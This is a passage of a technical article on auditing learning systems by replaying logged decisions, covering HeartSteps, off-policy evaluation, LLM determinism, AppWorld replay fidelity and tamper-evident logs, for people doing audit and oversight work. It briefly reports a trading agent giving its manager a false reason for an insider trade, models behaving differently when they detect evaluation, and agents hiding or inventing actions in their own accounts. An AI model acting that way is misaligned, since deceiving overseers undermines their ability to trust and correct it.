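# Counterfactual replay of past decisions as a way to audit AI systems that learn

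## What a replay audit asks

Counterfactual replay is a method of auditing software that makes the same kind of decision many times and learns from the results. An auditor takes the stored record of past decisions, changes one thing and runs the record again to estimate what would have happened. The auditor may change how the system chooses, remove a batch of data, substitute a new model or alter the system's memory. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains how to answer such questions about advertisements on the search engine Bing, and later researchers have asked similar questions about hospital records, recommendation feeds and chatbots.

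Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes audits before a system's release, which test it under conditions resembling its expected use, from audits after release, which examine what it actually did. Replay always starts from a record of actual use, but it can still inform a release decision because an auditor can run a new model on records from an old one.

### A walking app

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which 91 people with high blood pressure used it. Five times a day, the app either sent a suggestion to be active or sent nothing. Before each choice it recorded the person's location, the temperature, recent step counts, recent app use, and a running tally of past prompts in which each prompt's weight fell by 5 per cent from one decision point to the next. It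 then counted the person's steps over the following 30 minutes. Every night the software used the day's results to update a separate estimate for each person of how much a suggestion helped in a given context. The chance of sending a suggestion was fixed for the first week, and after that it depended on the updated estimate.

That nightly revision makes HeartSteps an *adaptive system*, one whose later decisions depend on data from its earlier ones. Periodic retraining and stored memory can create the same dependence. For example, a trading agent might save a belief about a company on Monday and buy shares because of it on Friday. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which past data shape the current decision, the decision affects what the person does, and the person's behaviour becomes the next data.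 An early coincidence can therefore affect decisions long afterwards. If a suggestion in the first week happens to precede a long walk, the app may send suggestions more often after that week, and the record will then contain more of them.

The *log* is the stored record of what the system saw, what it chose and what followed. One HeartSteps entry might hold the context at two o'clock on a Tuesday, whether the system sent a suggestion, and the user's steps over the next half hour. The *decision rule*, called a policy in the technical literature, maps a situation to a choice or to probabilities over choices. The HeartSteps rule set the probability of sending a suggestion, which was 0.25 in the first week of messages. After that, the probability depended on the nightly estimates, but the designers always kept it between 0.2 and 0.8.

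The *propensity* is the probability that the rule in force assigned to the choice it made. If the rule gave a 0.7 chance of sending, the propensity is 0.7 if the app sent and 0.3 if it did not. When the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, the app never sent, so the propensity of sending nothing was 1. Many logs lack this number. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that technology firms do not routinely store it, because calculating it over a large catalogue of items takes a lot of computation.

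### Four questions

To check whether a recorded decision can be reproduced, the auditor replays it without changing anything. For HeartSteps, the auditor loads the estimates the program was using that day, feeds in the logged context and checks that the program computes the same probability of sending. The app then made a random draw, so reproducing the choice itself also requires the stored draw or the seed that generated it.

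Agents built on language models often fail even this modest check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites tests in which leading models were only 50 to 96 per cent repeatable on identical inputs. Small models that repeated themselves almost perfectly were accurate only 20 to 42 per cent of the time, so a reproducible decision can still be bad. An agent's own explanation is no substitute for a rerun. In one experiment the survey describes, an agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade.

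An auditor may want to know how another decision rule would have performed. For example, the 91 participants might have walked more if HeartSteps had sent suggestions only after inactive mornings. The rule that produced the log is the *logging rule*, and the one the auditor wants to evaluate is the *target rule*. The auditor leaves the logged records unchanged but gives more weight to choices the target rule would have made more often than the logging rule. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into a learning system for Google's Fitbit activity trackers. The system reweighted its own past records to estimate how well new rules for choosing messages would perform.

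An auditor might want to know which past data changed the system's behaviour, such as the data that led HeartSteps to start prompting one participant so often in the third week. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the learner, the part of the software that turns data into a decision rule, with some of the data removed or altered, and compare the resulting system with the original, because reweighting outcomes does not show which data caused the change.

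One kind of replay audit gives logged inputs to a new model to see how it would respond. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a candidate model write the next reply. They then used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

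### The outcomes a log leaves out

Suppose HeartSteps sends no suggestion at two o'clock on Tuesday, and the user takes 300 steps in the next half hour. The log records those 300 steps, but not how many the user would have taken after a suggestion. Every decision log has this gap, because each occasion allows only one choice and the log can record only the outcome of that choice.

| Question | What the auditor changes | What the log lacks |
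|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor reproduce the recorded decision? | Nothing | Nothing, if the record is complete |
| How would another decision rule have performed? | The decision rule | Outcomes of choices that the logging rule did not make |
| Which past data changed the behaviour? | The data that reach the learner | Later choices of the altered learner, and their outcomes |
| What would a new model do with the same inputs? | The model | The new model's choices, which a rerun supplies, and people's reactions to them, which it does not |

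To check whether a decision can be reproduced, the auditor has both the stored output and the recomputed one and compares them. The other questions are counterfactual, so the auditor has to estimate at least part of what would have happened.

Comparing average outcomes does not show what would have happened under a different choice. HeartSteps sent more suggestions in contexts where its estimates favoured them, so the half hours with a suggestion differed from those without one before any message arrived. This is *confounding*, in which whatever influenced the choice also influenced the outcome. Bottou and colleagues give the example of two treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83 per cent of 350 patients, and open surgery in 78 per cent of another 350. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73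 against 69). The less invasive procedure did better overall because doctors had given it to more of the easy cases.

When the app chooses at random with known propensities, an audit can estimate the missing outcomes, but only on average. Across many occasions with the same context, the ones that brought a suggestion differ from the rest only by chance, so the outcomes of one group can stand in for the missing outcomes of the other. The steps that would have followed a suggestion on that particular Tuesday remain unknown. The method doesn't work for drivers, because the app never sent them a suggestion.

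### Fixing a question about data

The question "Did this data matter?" has no single answer until the auditor chooses what to alter, what happens to later data, and which result to measure. None of these choices determines the others. Rege (2026) argues in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that papers on the subject often appear to disagree about methods when they have in fact made one of these choices differently.

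The auditor may alter a single entry, a day of data, or everything from one participant, and also has to define what removal means. Rege leaves the event in the history and cancels only its effect on learning. In HeartSteps, canceling Monday's update this way leaves Monday's suggestion in the running tally of prompts. Deleting the suggestion would also lower the tally, which may change the probability of sending a suggestion on Tuesday for a reason unrelated to what the app learned.

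For later data there are two main options.

- *Frozen-log replay* reruns the learner with the change and feeds it all later data exactly as the log recorded them. It isolates the effect on learning along the course that events actually took.
- *Re-collected replay* reruns the learner with the change and lets it make its own later choices, which bring in new data. It captures the whole effect, including the part that comes from gathering different data.

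A two-day example shows the difference between a frozen-log replay and a re-collected replay. Suppose that in the third week the app has a 0.5 chance of sending a suggestion. It sends one on Monday, a long walk follows, and the nightly update raises the chance to 0.7. On Tuesday the app sends another. The auditor now cancels Monday's update. A frozen-log replay still uses Tuesday's suggestion and the steps that followed, although the altered app would have sent it only half the time. A re-collected replay redraws Tuesday's choice with a 0.5 chance of sending. If the draw comes out as no suggestion, the auditor needs a step count from another source, such as a simulator or comparable entries in the log. Rege proves that the two replays can disagree. They agree where later data do not depend on the learner. This was the case in HeartSteps during the first week of messages, when the software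 was already learning but the probabilities were fixed, so altering an early entry could not have changed what the app sent for the rest of that week.

An audit might measure the learner's internal estimate, its probability of sending in a given context, or the number of steps people take. A change in one of these may not change the others. For example, if the estimates already push the probability to its ceiling of 0.8, removing some data may change the estimate without changing the app's behaviour. An auditor who reports that the data "had an effect" should say which of these it affected.

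### Fresh tests and live trials

Instead of replaying old cases, an auditor can write new ones. For HeartSteps, these might include a heatwave, or a user who has ignored every prompt for ten days. Invented cases can cover situations that the log may not contain, and nobody is subject to the decisions the system makes in them. Diakopoulos considers testing before release especially necessary for rare or high-risk situations.

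Purpose-built tests are a poor guide to how often something will happen. Williams and colleagues give three reasons for chatbots. A test suite may miss uses that would reveal a fault. Its prompts are unrepresentative because testers choose difficult ones. And models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Replaying ordinary conversations largely avoids the biased choice of prompts and removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Coverage then depends on replaying enough conversations and using a method sensitive enough to detect the fault. Replay is therefore better for measuring frequency, but Williams and colleagues still rely on purpose-built tests for rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary use may not contain.

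Replay also exposes nobody to a new decision, but it uses people's records and so reduces their privacy. For its study, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed the company to use their data for improving models. It removed identifying information automatically and published only aggregate figures.

A live randomised trial shows how people respond to the changed system, which neither method does. It assigns people to versions of the system by chance, so the assignment doesn't depend on any confounding influence, known or unknown. Lee and colleagues assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no study messages, and the others received messages chosen at random, by fixed rules based on an opening survey, or by a learning system. The main analysis covered 7,711 people, after withdrawals and exclusions. In the second month the learning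 group had gained 210 more daily steps than the group without messages. Its lead was 147 steps over random messages and 135 over the fixed rules, both too small to distinguish from chance. A month earlier its lead over random messages had been 218 steps and statistically significant, so an evaluation that stopped there would have overstated the system's advantage.

Off-policy evaluation can compare candidate rules before anyone is exposed to them, and rule out those for which the log offers too little support. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that it does not measure whether people find a system usable, whether they follow its advice, or how their work changes around it. Zhao therefore recommends starting with replay and simulation, then running the system silently, with nobody acting on its output, and then moving to controlled trials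 where the risk permits. Such trials are much easier to justify for a prompt to take a walk than for a dangerous treatment.

Trials have other drawbacks. Bottou and colleagues found that each one required a complete working version of the proposed change and typically took a couple of months, and that the available traffic limited how many they could run. Trials also place demands on participants. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, warn that prompting people too often can burden them, dull their response and drive them away from an app. In the Fitbit trial, 11.3 per cent of participants withdrew, but the rate was highest, at 13.5 per cent, in the group that received no messages, so the trial does not show that messages drove people out.

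Replay still requires some experimenting on people, because a useful log must include random choices that affected them. The first HeartSteps trial randomised 60–40 between sending a suggestion and sending nothing. In later versions the designers let the app learn but kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues think this probably reduced the benefit to participants in the short run, in exchange for data that analysts could reuse.

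## Recording decisions so that they can be replayed

Random choices are useful to an auditor only if the system stores their probabilities when it makes them. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that picked news stories for the MSN homepage and learned from readers' clicks. The service logged the context, the choice and its probability at the moment of decision, because other programs might change the data soon afterwards. For example, a separate program updated each reader's browsing history, so the history the learner found later could differ from the one the decision rule had used.

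To measure the damage from bad records, the Microsoft team corrupted part of a day's MSN data and trained a decision rule on it. They compared the rule's estimated performance on the corrupted data with an estimate from untouched data. With correct records, the two estimates were within 5 per cent of each other. MSN's editors sometimes override the system to pin a breaking story, and the log is wrong if it pairs the editor's choice with the system's propensity. When the team simulated this fault for 10 per cent of choices, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. Deleting readers' demographic details led to a difference of a factor of 2.4. The largest error, a factor of 8.7, came from listing the chosen story among the inputs, which gave the learner information that is unavailable when a rule makes its choice.

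Outcomes also need careful recording, because they arrive late and at different speeds. If clicks on some stories arrive sooner, a learner that uses each click immediately will favour those stories. The MSN service therefore waited ten minutes after every decision before passing the record to the learner. When the team sent the learner clicks on the two most popular stories early, performance looked 1.3 times better in training than in testing.

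| What to store | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the system saw them | Recompute the decision |
| The options available | Tell whether another rule's choice was possible |
| The choice, its propensity and any override | Reweight the record correctly |
| Model, prompt and code versions, with the settings actually used | Run the same system again |
| The random seed and the position in the random sequence | Reproduce the draw |
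| Tool calls, with their arguments, responses and errors | Separate a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Know what information the agent had |
| The order of updates and the data in each | Rebuild the learner as it was on a given day |
| The outcome, its arrival time and the waiting period | Distinguish a late response from none |

The log must also record what the algorithm chose separately from what reached the person. Oralytics is an app that learns when to prompt people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a timeout between two of the app's programs once caused some participants' phones to receive blank schedules. The algorithm had worked properly, so an auditor who read only its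 output would have counted prompts that nobody received. The team recorded which participants and decision times the fault affected.

Oralytics also had a fallback for phones that lost contact. Each schedule covered 70 days and used a fixed probability of 0.5 after the first two weeks. An auditor who recomputed those later probabilities from the person's latest brushing data would get the wrong numbers. Trella and colleagues saved the probabilities themselves, along with the seeds, code versions and raw sensor data, because a software fix during the trial could make the probabilities hard to reconstruct.

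To rebuild a learner, an auditor needs its updates in the order in which the learner processed them. The MSN service recorded that order because events could arrive out of sequence. It also stored each decision with the identifier of the model that made it. The service derived the seed for each random draw from the event's identifier, which let an engineer repeat any draw without rerunning everything before it.

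Agents built on language models add tool calls, retries and retrieved documents to this list, and their logs can be wrong in less obvious ways. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 agent runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. The logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature (a setting that controls randomness) of zero, although the program had never sent one. The program also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed between runs, replacing the tool outputs with empty lists. When it couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default without marking it as one.

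### Replaying with nothing changed

An audit should start by replaying the log unaltered. If the result differs from the original run, differences that appear in an altered replay may come from the replay process rather than the alteration. This test also finds faults in the log. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures by finding where an offline rerun first differed from the live run, which in some cases revealed that the system had dropped data.

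The auditor first has to decide what the replay will hold fixed. If the agent calls live tools again, it may get different answers because the outside data have changed. Supplying the stored responses avoids this only while the agent makes the same requests as before, so the auditor also needs a rule for new requests. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes recording every input that could vary, including the language model's replies, and reporting how often the replayed actions match the original ones instead of assuming that they will.

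The result also depends on whether the auditor compares decisions or tool calls. In Khatchadourian's data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26 per cent. In one case with a negative trade price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. Another model sometimes called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

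The number of repeats also matters, because a system tested three times can look more repeatable than an identical one tested eight times. If an agent gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 per cent, while eight runs will all agree only 43 per cent of the time.

### Why an unchanged replay fails

The simplest reason a replay may not match the original run is that the agent's environment has changed. A database may now hold a different account balance from the one the agent saw, or a login credential may have expired, so that the replay stops at a request the original run completed. The agent may also have overwritten its own memory since then. Keeping copies of the data, the clock time and the credentials from the original run prevents most of these problems.

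Random numbers are easier to miss. A program's random number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, so resetting the seed partway through a run restarts the sequence instead of continuing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 mid-run states, restored five identical copies of each, and continued each copy with a fixed script instead of a language model.

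The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. Every copy had restarted the random sequence at the same wrong place. Once the researchers saved and restored the position in the sequence, the differences disappeared. An auditor should therefore compare replays with the original run. An auditor who compared only the replays with each other, or only the final grades, would have missed this fault, because the replays all agreed and the task grade never changed.

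### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At temperature zero it always picks the token it scores highest, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. On a shared server it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

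The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Language models add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition slightly changes the scores they give to possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

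Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between replies to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays almost no part when a model generates text. When the lab rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement.

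The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea, and the slowdown from determinism has shrunk quickly. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 per cent. By November, *BlockLock* (2026) had reduced the added delay to between 5.4 and 6.9 per cent by fixing the shape of the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, instead fixed the few values through which the batch affects the choice of calculation. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Determinism matters for an audit because, as they also showed, a change in load alone altered a standard server's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

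These guarantees hold only for one deployment with fixed settings. A different graphics processor or a software update can change the results, so the log has to identify both the hardware and the software. An auditor who reaches a model only through a company's public service usually controls neither, and some leading models don't accept a temperature setting at all. The auditor can then store the original replies and report a match rate over a stated number of repeats. (Retraining a model adds variation of its own, which matters for audits that remove data.)

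### The AppWorld study

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a replay's success depends on how it is compared with the original run. They used AppWorld, a test environment in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Liu and Lu reran the agent's archived code without calling a language model, so variation in the model's replies could not affect the results.

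Liu and Lu replayed each run in two ways. The first used the declared settings, with the random number generator seeded at the start. The second also reset the generator to the same seed before every step. They did each replay twice, making 284 attempts in total, and counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the archive.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
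|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished, even when the researchers allowed it ten minutes, so its final state is unknown.

Under the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was in text giving a login token's expiry time, which the simulated app chose at random. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run anyway, 24 of these runs ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. The remaining 4 runs printed the right text throughout but left different rows in the phone app's database, including different password reset codes.

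The number of login requests accounts for nearly all of the pattern. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed the strictest comparison under both kinds of replay. Of the 30 runs with more, only 1 passed under the declared settings, while 27 passed when the random number generator was reset at every step. Liu and Lu do not know how the original program handled its random numbers, so the higher score doesn't show that resetting the generator this way is a good general method for restoring a run.

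*Replay fidelity* is how closely an unchanged replay reproduces the original run. An auditor who reports it has to name the measure, because the same replays with the declared settings reproduced 59 per cent of the runs by one measure and 99 per cent by another. The right measure depends on the audit. The test verdict may be enough for counting failures. If a live agent will continue from the replayed state, the printed text matters too, because the agent will read it and may act on it.

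The timing of the comparison can also change the score. AppWorld's test program switched some apps to a different copy of the database, so saving the data after the tests would have lowered the strict totals from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. Saving it before the tests avoids this.

Even a replay that passes every check may diverge later. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed the strictest comparison under both kinds of replay and whose database rows also matched. When both replays then made the same request for a password reset code, they printed the same response but stored different codes, because their random number generators had reached different positions. Giving both generators the same seed just before the request removed the difference.

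Resetting the generator had a more serious effect in a second test on that run. The agent had logged in 20 times. Each login produced a different token under the declared settings, but the same token every time when the generator was reset. Liu and Lu had each replay log out and then use the first token to add a playlist. When the tokens differed, logging out cancelled only the latest one and the request succeeded, but when they were all the same, logging out cancelled the token the request needed and the app refused it. The earlier checks had missed this because the run printed only its first token and the database did not record cancelled ones.

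The researchers designed both tests to expose hidden differences, so the results do not show how often such divergence occurs. A smaller check of 12 cases in another test environment found no mismatches. An auditor who plans to change something partway through a run should still test whether two unchanged replays match after that point.

### Checking the log and the model from outside

An outside auditor also needs to know that the operator has supplied the whole log and the right model. The basic tool is a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one character. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later one to keep the hashes consistent. If the operator regularly publishes the latest hash or deposits it with someone else, it cannot later rewrite the log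 undetected.

A hash does not show that an entry was true or that the operator recorded every decision. Hashing Khatchadourian's logs would have preserved the false temperature setting. To check completeness, the auditor needs a second record from a different source. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes software that intercepts an agent's tool calls, commands and file changes and writes them to a log the agent cannot alter. Comparing this log with the agent's own account reveals actions the agent hid or invented, such as when it reports searching one region but searches another. The comparison does not verify the agent's stated reasons. An operator could also tamper with the interception software, so records held by another company, such as a message provider's count of deliveries, are stronger evidence.

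For ordinary software, *reproducible builds* help auditors establish which program they are examining. In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces an identical file, so anyone can build the program and compare hashes. A model's name gives much weaker assurance. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the name refers to a service whose weights, hidden instructions, filters and hardware can all change without notice. OpenAI attaches a fingerprint to its replies that is meant to identify the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint over two months and found that none of six model names, including names with a fixed date, was stable enough to identify one system.

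Sometimes the provider is not running the advertised model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. These mismatches do not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a service with a single reference copy confuses model substitution with legitimate choices, such as a different temperature or default instructions.

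An auditor who has the model's weights can run a more sensitive test. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model, using the provider's random seed, and check whether each token is the one the copy would have picked. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Given 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly when a model had been compressed to 4-bit numbers.

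When the weights are secret, the provider can record hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a customer recomputes selected parts inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which code it is running. Karvonen and colleagues note that intermediate values alone don't prove that the model produced the text, because a provider could write any text, run the model over it and record genuine values. The auditor also has to check how the model picked each token.

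In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) proposes a way for the public to check companies' safety tests. A company may publish tests before releasing a model, but outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model is the one they use or that the transcripts are complete. Under the proposal, companies would include a hash in the name of each deployed version and use deterministic inference so that the version can be replayed. They would record the safety tests in a trusted execution environment and deposit the exact model with a third party, for release on a schedule fixed in advance. Once the model was released, the public could rerun the tests.

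Deterministic inference now has less overhead, which makes the replay part of this plan much more practical than it was in 2025. But the hash would have to cover the hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights. A sealed record of the safety tests also would not show what the model did after release. Tang also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 30 minutes of computation for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proofs would suit only very small samples.

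### Acceptance checklist

An auditor can accept a log for replay if:

- a random sample of entries contains every item in the table of what to store, and the number of entries agrees with a record that the operator does not control;
- recomputed propensities match the stored ones, and the log marks overrides, fallbacks and missing values;
- the auditor has compared unchanged replays with the original run and reported each measure separately, counting unfinished attempts as unknown;
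- two unchanged replays stay together beyond the point where the audit will make its change;
- the operator deposited the log's hashes elsewhere before it knew which records the auditor would examine;
- evidence other than the model's name links the replayed model to the deployed one.

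## Estimating how a different decision rule would have performed

An auditor with a sound log can estimate how a target rule would have performed without running it. Suppose a system has made 1,000 decisions, each time choosing action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. Action 1 succeeded in 240 of 800 cases and action 2 in 100 of 200, for an overall success rate of 34 per cent.

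The auditor wants to evaluate two target rules, one that always takes action 2 and an even mix that takes each action with probability 0.5. Because actions were assigned purely at random, the success rates of 0.30 for action 1 and 0.50 for action 2 should hold for the whole set of cases, within sampling error. Always taking action 2 should therefore score about 0.50, and the even mix about 0.40. In a real log, the propensities and success rates vary from case to case, and nobody knows the answers beforehand. Knowing them here makes it easier to see what each method does.

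### Keeping only the records that match

In *matching replay*, the auditor shows the target rule each logged situation, keeps the record if the rule makes the same choice as the log, and discards it otherwise. The estimate is the average outcome of the records that remain:

estimate = total outcome of matching records ÷ number of matching records

For "always action 2", the 200 action 2 records match, and the estimate is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50.

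The method assumes that the logging rule gave every action the same chance. If it did not, the estimate can be wrong, as it is for the even mix. If the auditor tosses a coin for each record to simulate the mix's choice, about 400 action 1 records will match, with 120 successes, and about 100 action 2 records, with 50 successes. The estimate is then 170 ÷ 500 = 0.34, which is the logging rule's success rate, because action 1 makes up 80 per cent of the matches, just as it did of the log. The auditor can correct this by discarding three-quarters of the matching action 1 records at random, leaving 100 records for each action. The estimate is then 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40, but it uses only a fifth of the log.

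Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested matching replay on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news story from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw stories picked at random, which produced about 40 million records. Another group saw whichever story had the highest estimated click rate, and the system updated that choice every five minutes. The researchers replayed the highest-click-rate rule on the random records and compared the resulting click rates with the live ones. They were very close, both for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole rule on each day. The error shrank at about the rate theory predicts, halving when the number of matching records quadrupled.

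Live visitors kept seeing the same winning story, and people may become less likely to click on a story each time they see it. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different story each time. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted a person's consecutive views of one story as a single visit. Without a correction like this, replaying decisions separately can miss effects that build up over several of them.

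Matching wastes a lot of data. With 20 stories to choose from, it discards about 19 records in every 20.

### Weighting the records

Importance weighting uses every record of a choice that the target rule might have made, and changes how much each one counts. The *importance weight* of a record is the target rule's probability of the logged choice divided by its propensity. If wᵢ is the weight of record i, yᵢ its outcome and n the number of records, then:

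estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ

For "always action 2", each action 2 record has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each action 1 record has a weight of 0. The estimate is 100 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50. For the even mix, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for action 1 and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for action 2. The estimate uses every record and is (240 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.40.

The method is right on average if the propensities are correct, the logging rule sometimes made every choice the target rule would make, and no hidden factor influenced both choices and outcomes. Even then, a single estimate can be far off, because a record with a propensity of 0.001 may count a thousand times. The *effective sample size* measures how much information uneven weights leave. It is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted log:

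effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 5,000 = 200 for "always action 2" and 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640 for the even mix. It is higher for the even mix because that rule is closer to what the system did. This figure doesn't take outcomes into account, and it can be misleadingly high if the log happens to contain none of the rare choices that would have received enormous weights, because the remaining weights then look even.

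A *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Suppose chance had produced 220 records of action 2, of which 110 were successes. Plain weighting would score "always action 2" at 110 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.55, although half the attempts still succeeded. The self-normalised estimate is 550 ÷ 1,100 = 0.50. In the original log, both methods give 0.50. Self-normalising narrows the 95 per cent margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.07, but it introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

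*Clipping* limits the largest weights. If the auditor caps weights at 2, the even mix scores (240 × 0.625 + 100 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.35, an estimate that varies less from one log to the next but is too low. Bottou and colleagues use a version that shows how large the error could be. They set every weight above the limit to zero, then calculate how much the excluded records could have contributed. With a limit of 2, only the action 1 records still count, and they contribute 0.15. Their weights average 0.5 over the whole log, so half of the target rule's behaviour is missing. That half could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so the answer is between 0.15 and 0.65.

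Bottou and colleagues call this range the inner interval and report it alongside an outer interval for ordinary sampling error. Collecting more data in the same way narrows the outer interval, but the inner one narrows only if the system tries the neglected choices more often.

Researchers tested the method on Bing's advertising system. An ad had to score above a threshold, called the reserve, to appear in the prominent space above the search results. The researchers could not simply rerun old searches with a different reserve, because nobody can compute whether a user shown a different page would have clicked. Weighting avoids this problem because it needs only the probabilities that the change affects. For five weeks the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 per cent of cases.

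The researchers used data from 22 million pages to estimate how other average reserves would have changed the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page. As a check, they ran a separate set of pages with reserves about 18 per cent lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The inner intervals widened sharply once the reserves left the range the experiment had explored. Randomising the reserves raised the number of prominent ads slightly but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The researchers assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change, so the test gives little evidence of what would happen once advertisers adjusted their bids.

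### Modelling the outcomes

An auditor can also train a model to predict the outcome of every action in every logged situation, and then average the predictions according to the target rule's probabilities. Let π(a|xᵢ) be the target rule's probability of action a in situation xᵢ, and m(xᵢ, a) the predicted outcome. Then:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a)

This method, called *outcome modelling* or the direct method, needs no propensities and avoids the instability that large weights cause. But the model has to be right, even about choices that are rare in the log. Many models pull predictions for small groups towards the overall average. If such a model predicts a success rate of 0.40 for action 2, the rule "always action 2" will score 0.40 instead of 0.50. A margin of error calculated on the assumption that the model is correct won't reveal this mistake.

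The *doubly robust* method starts with the model's estimate and uses weighted records to correct it:

estimate = model's estimate + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ))

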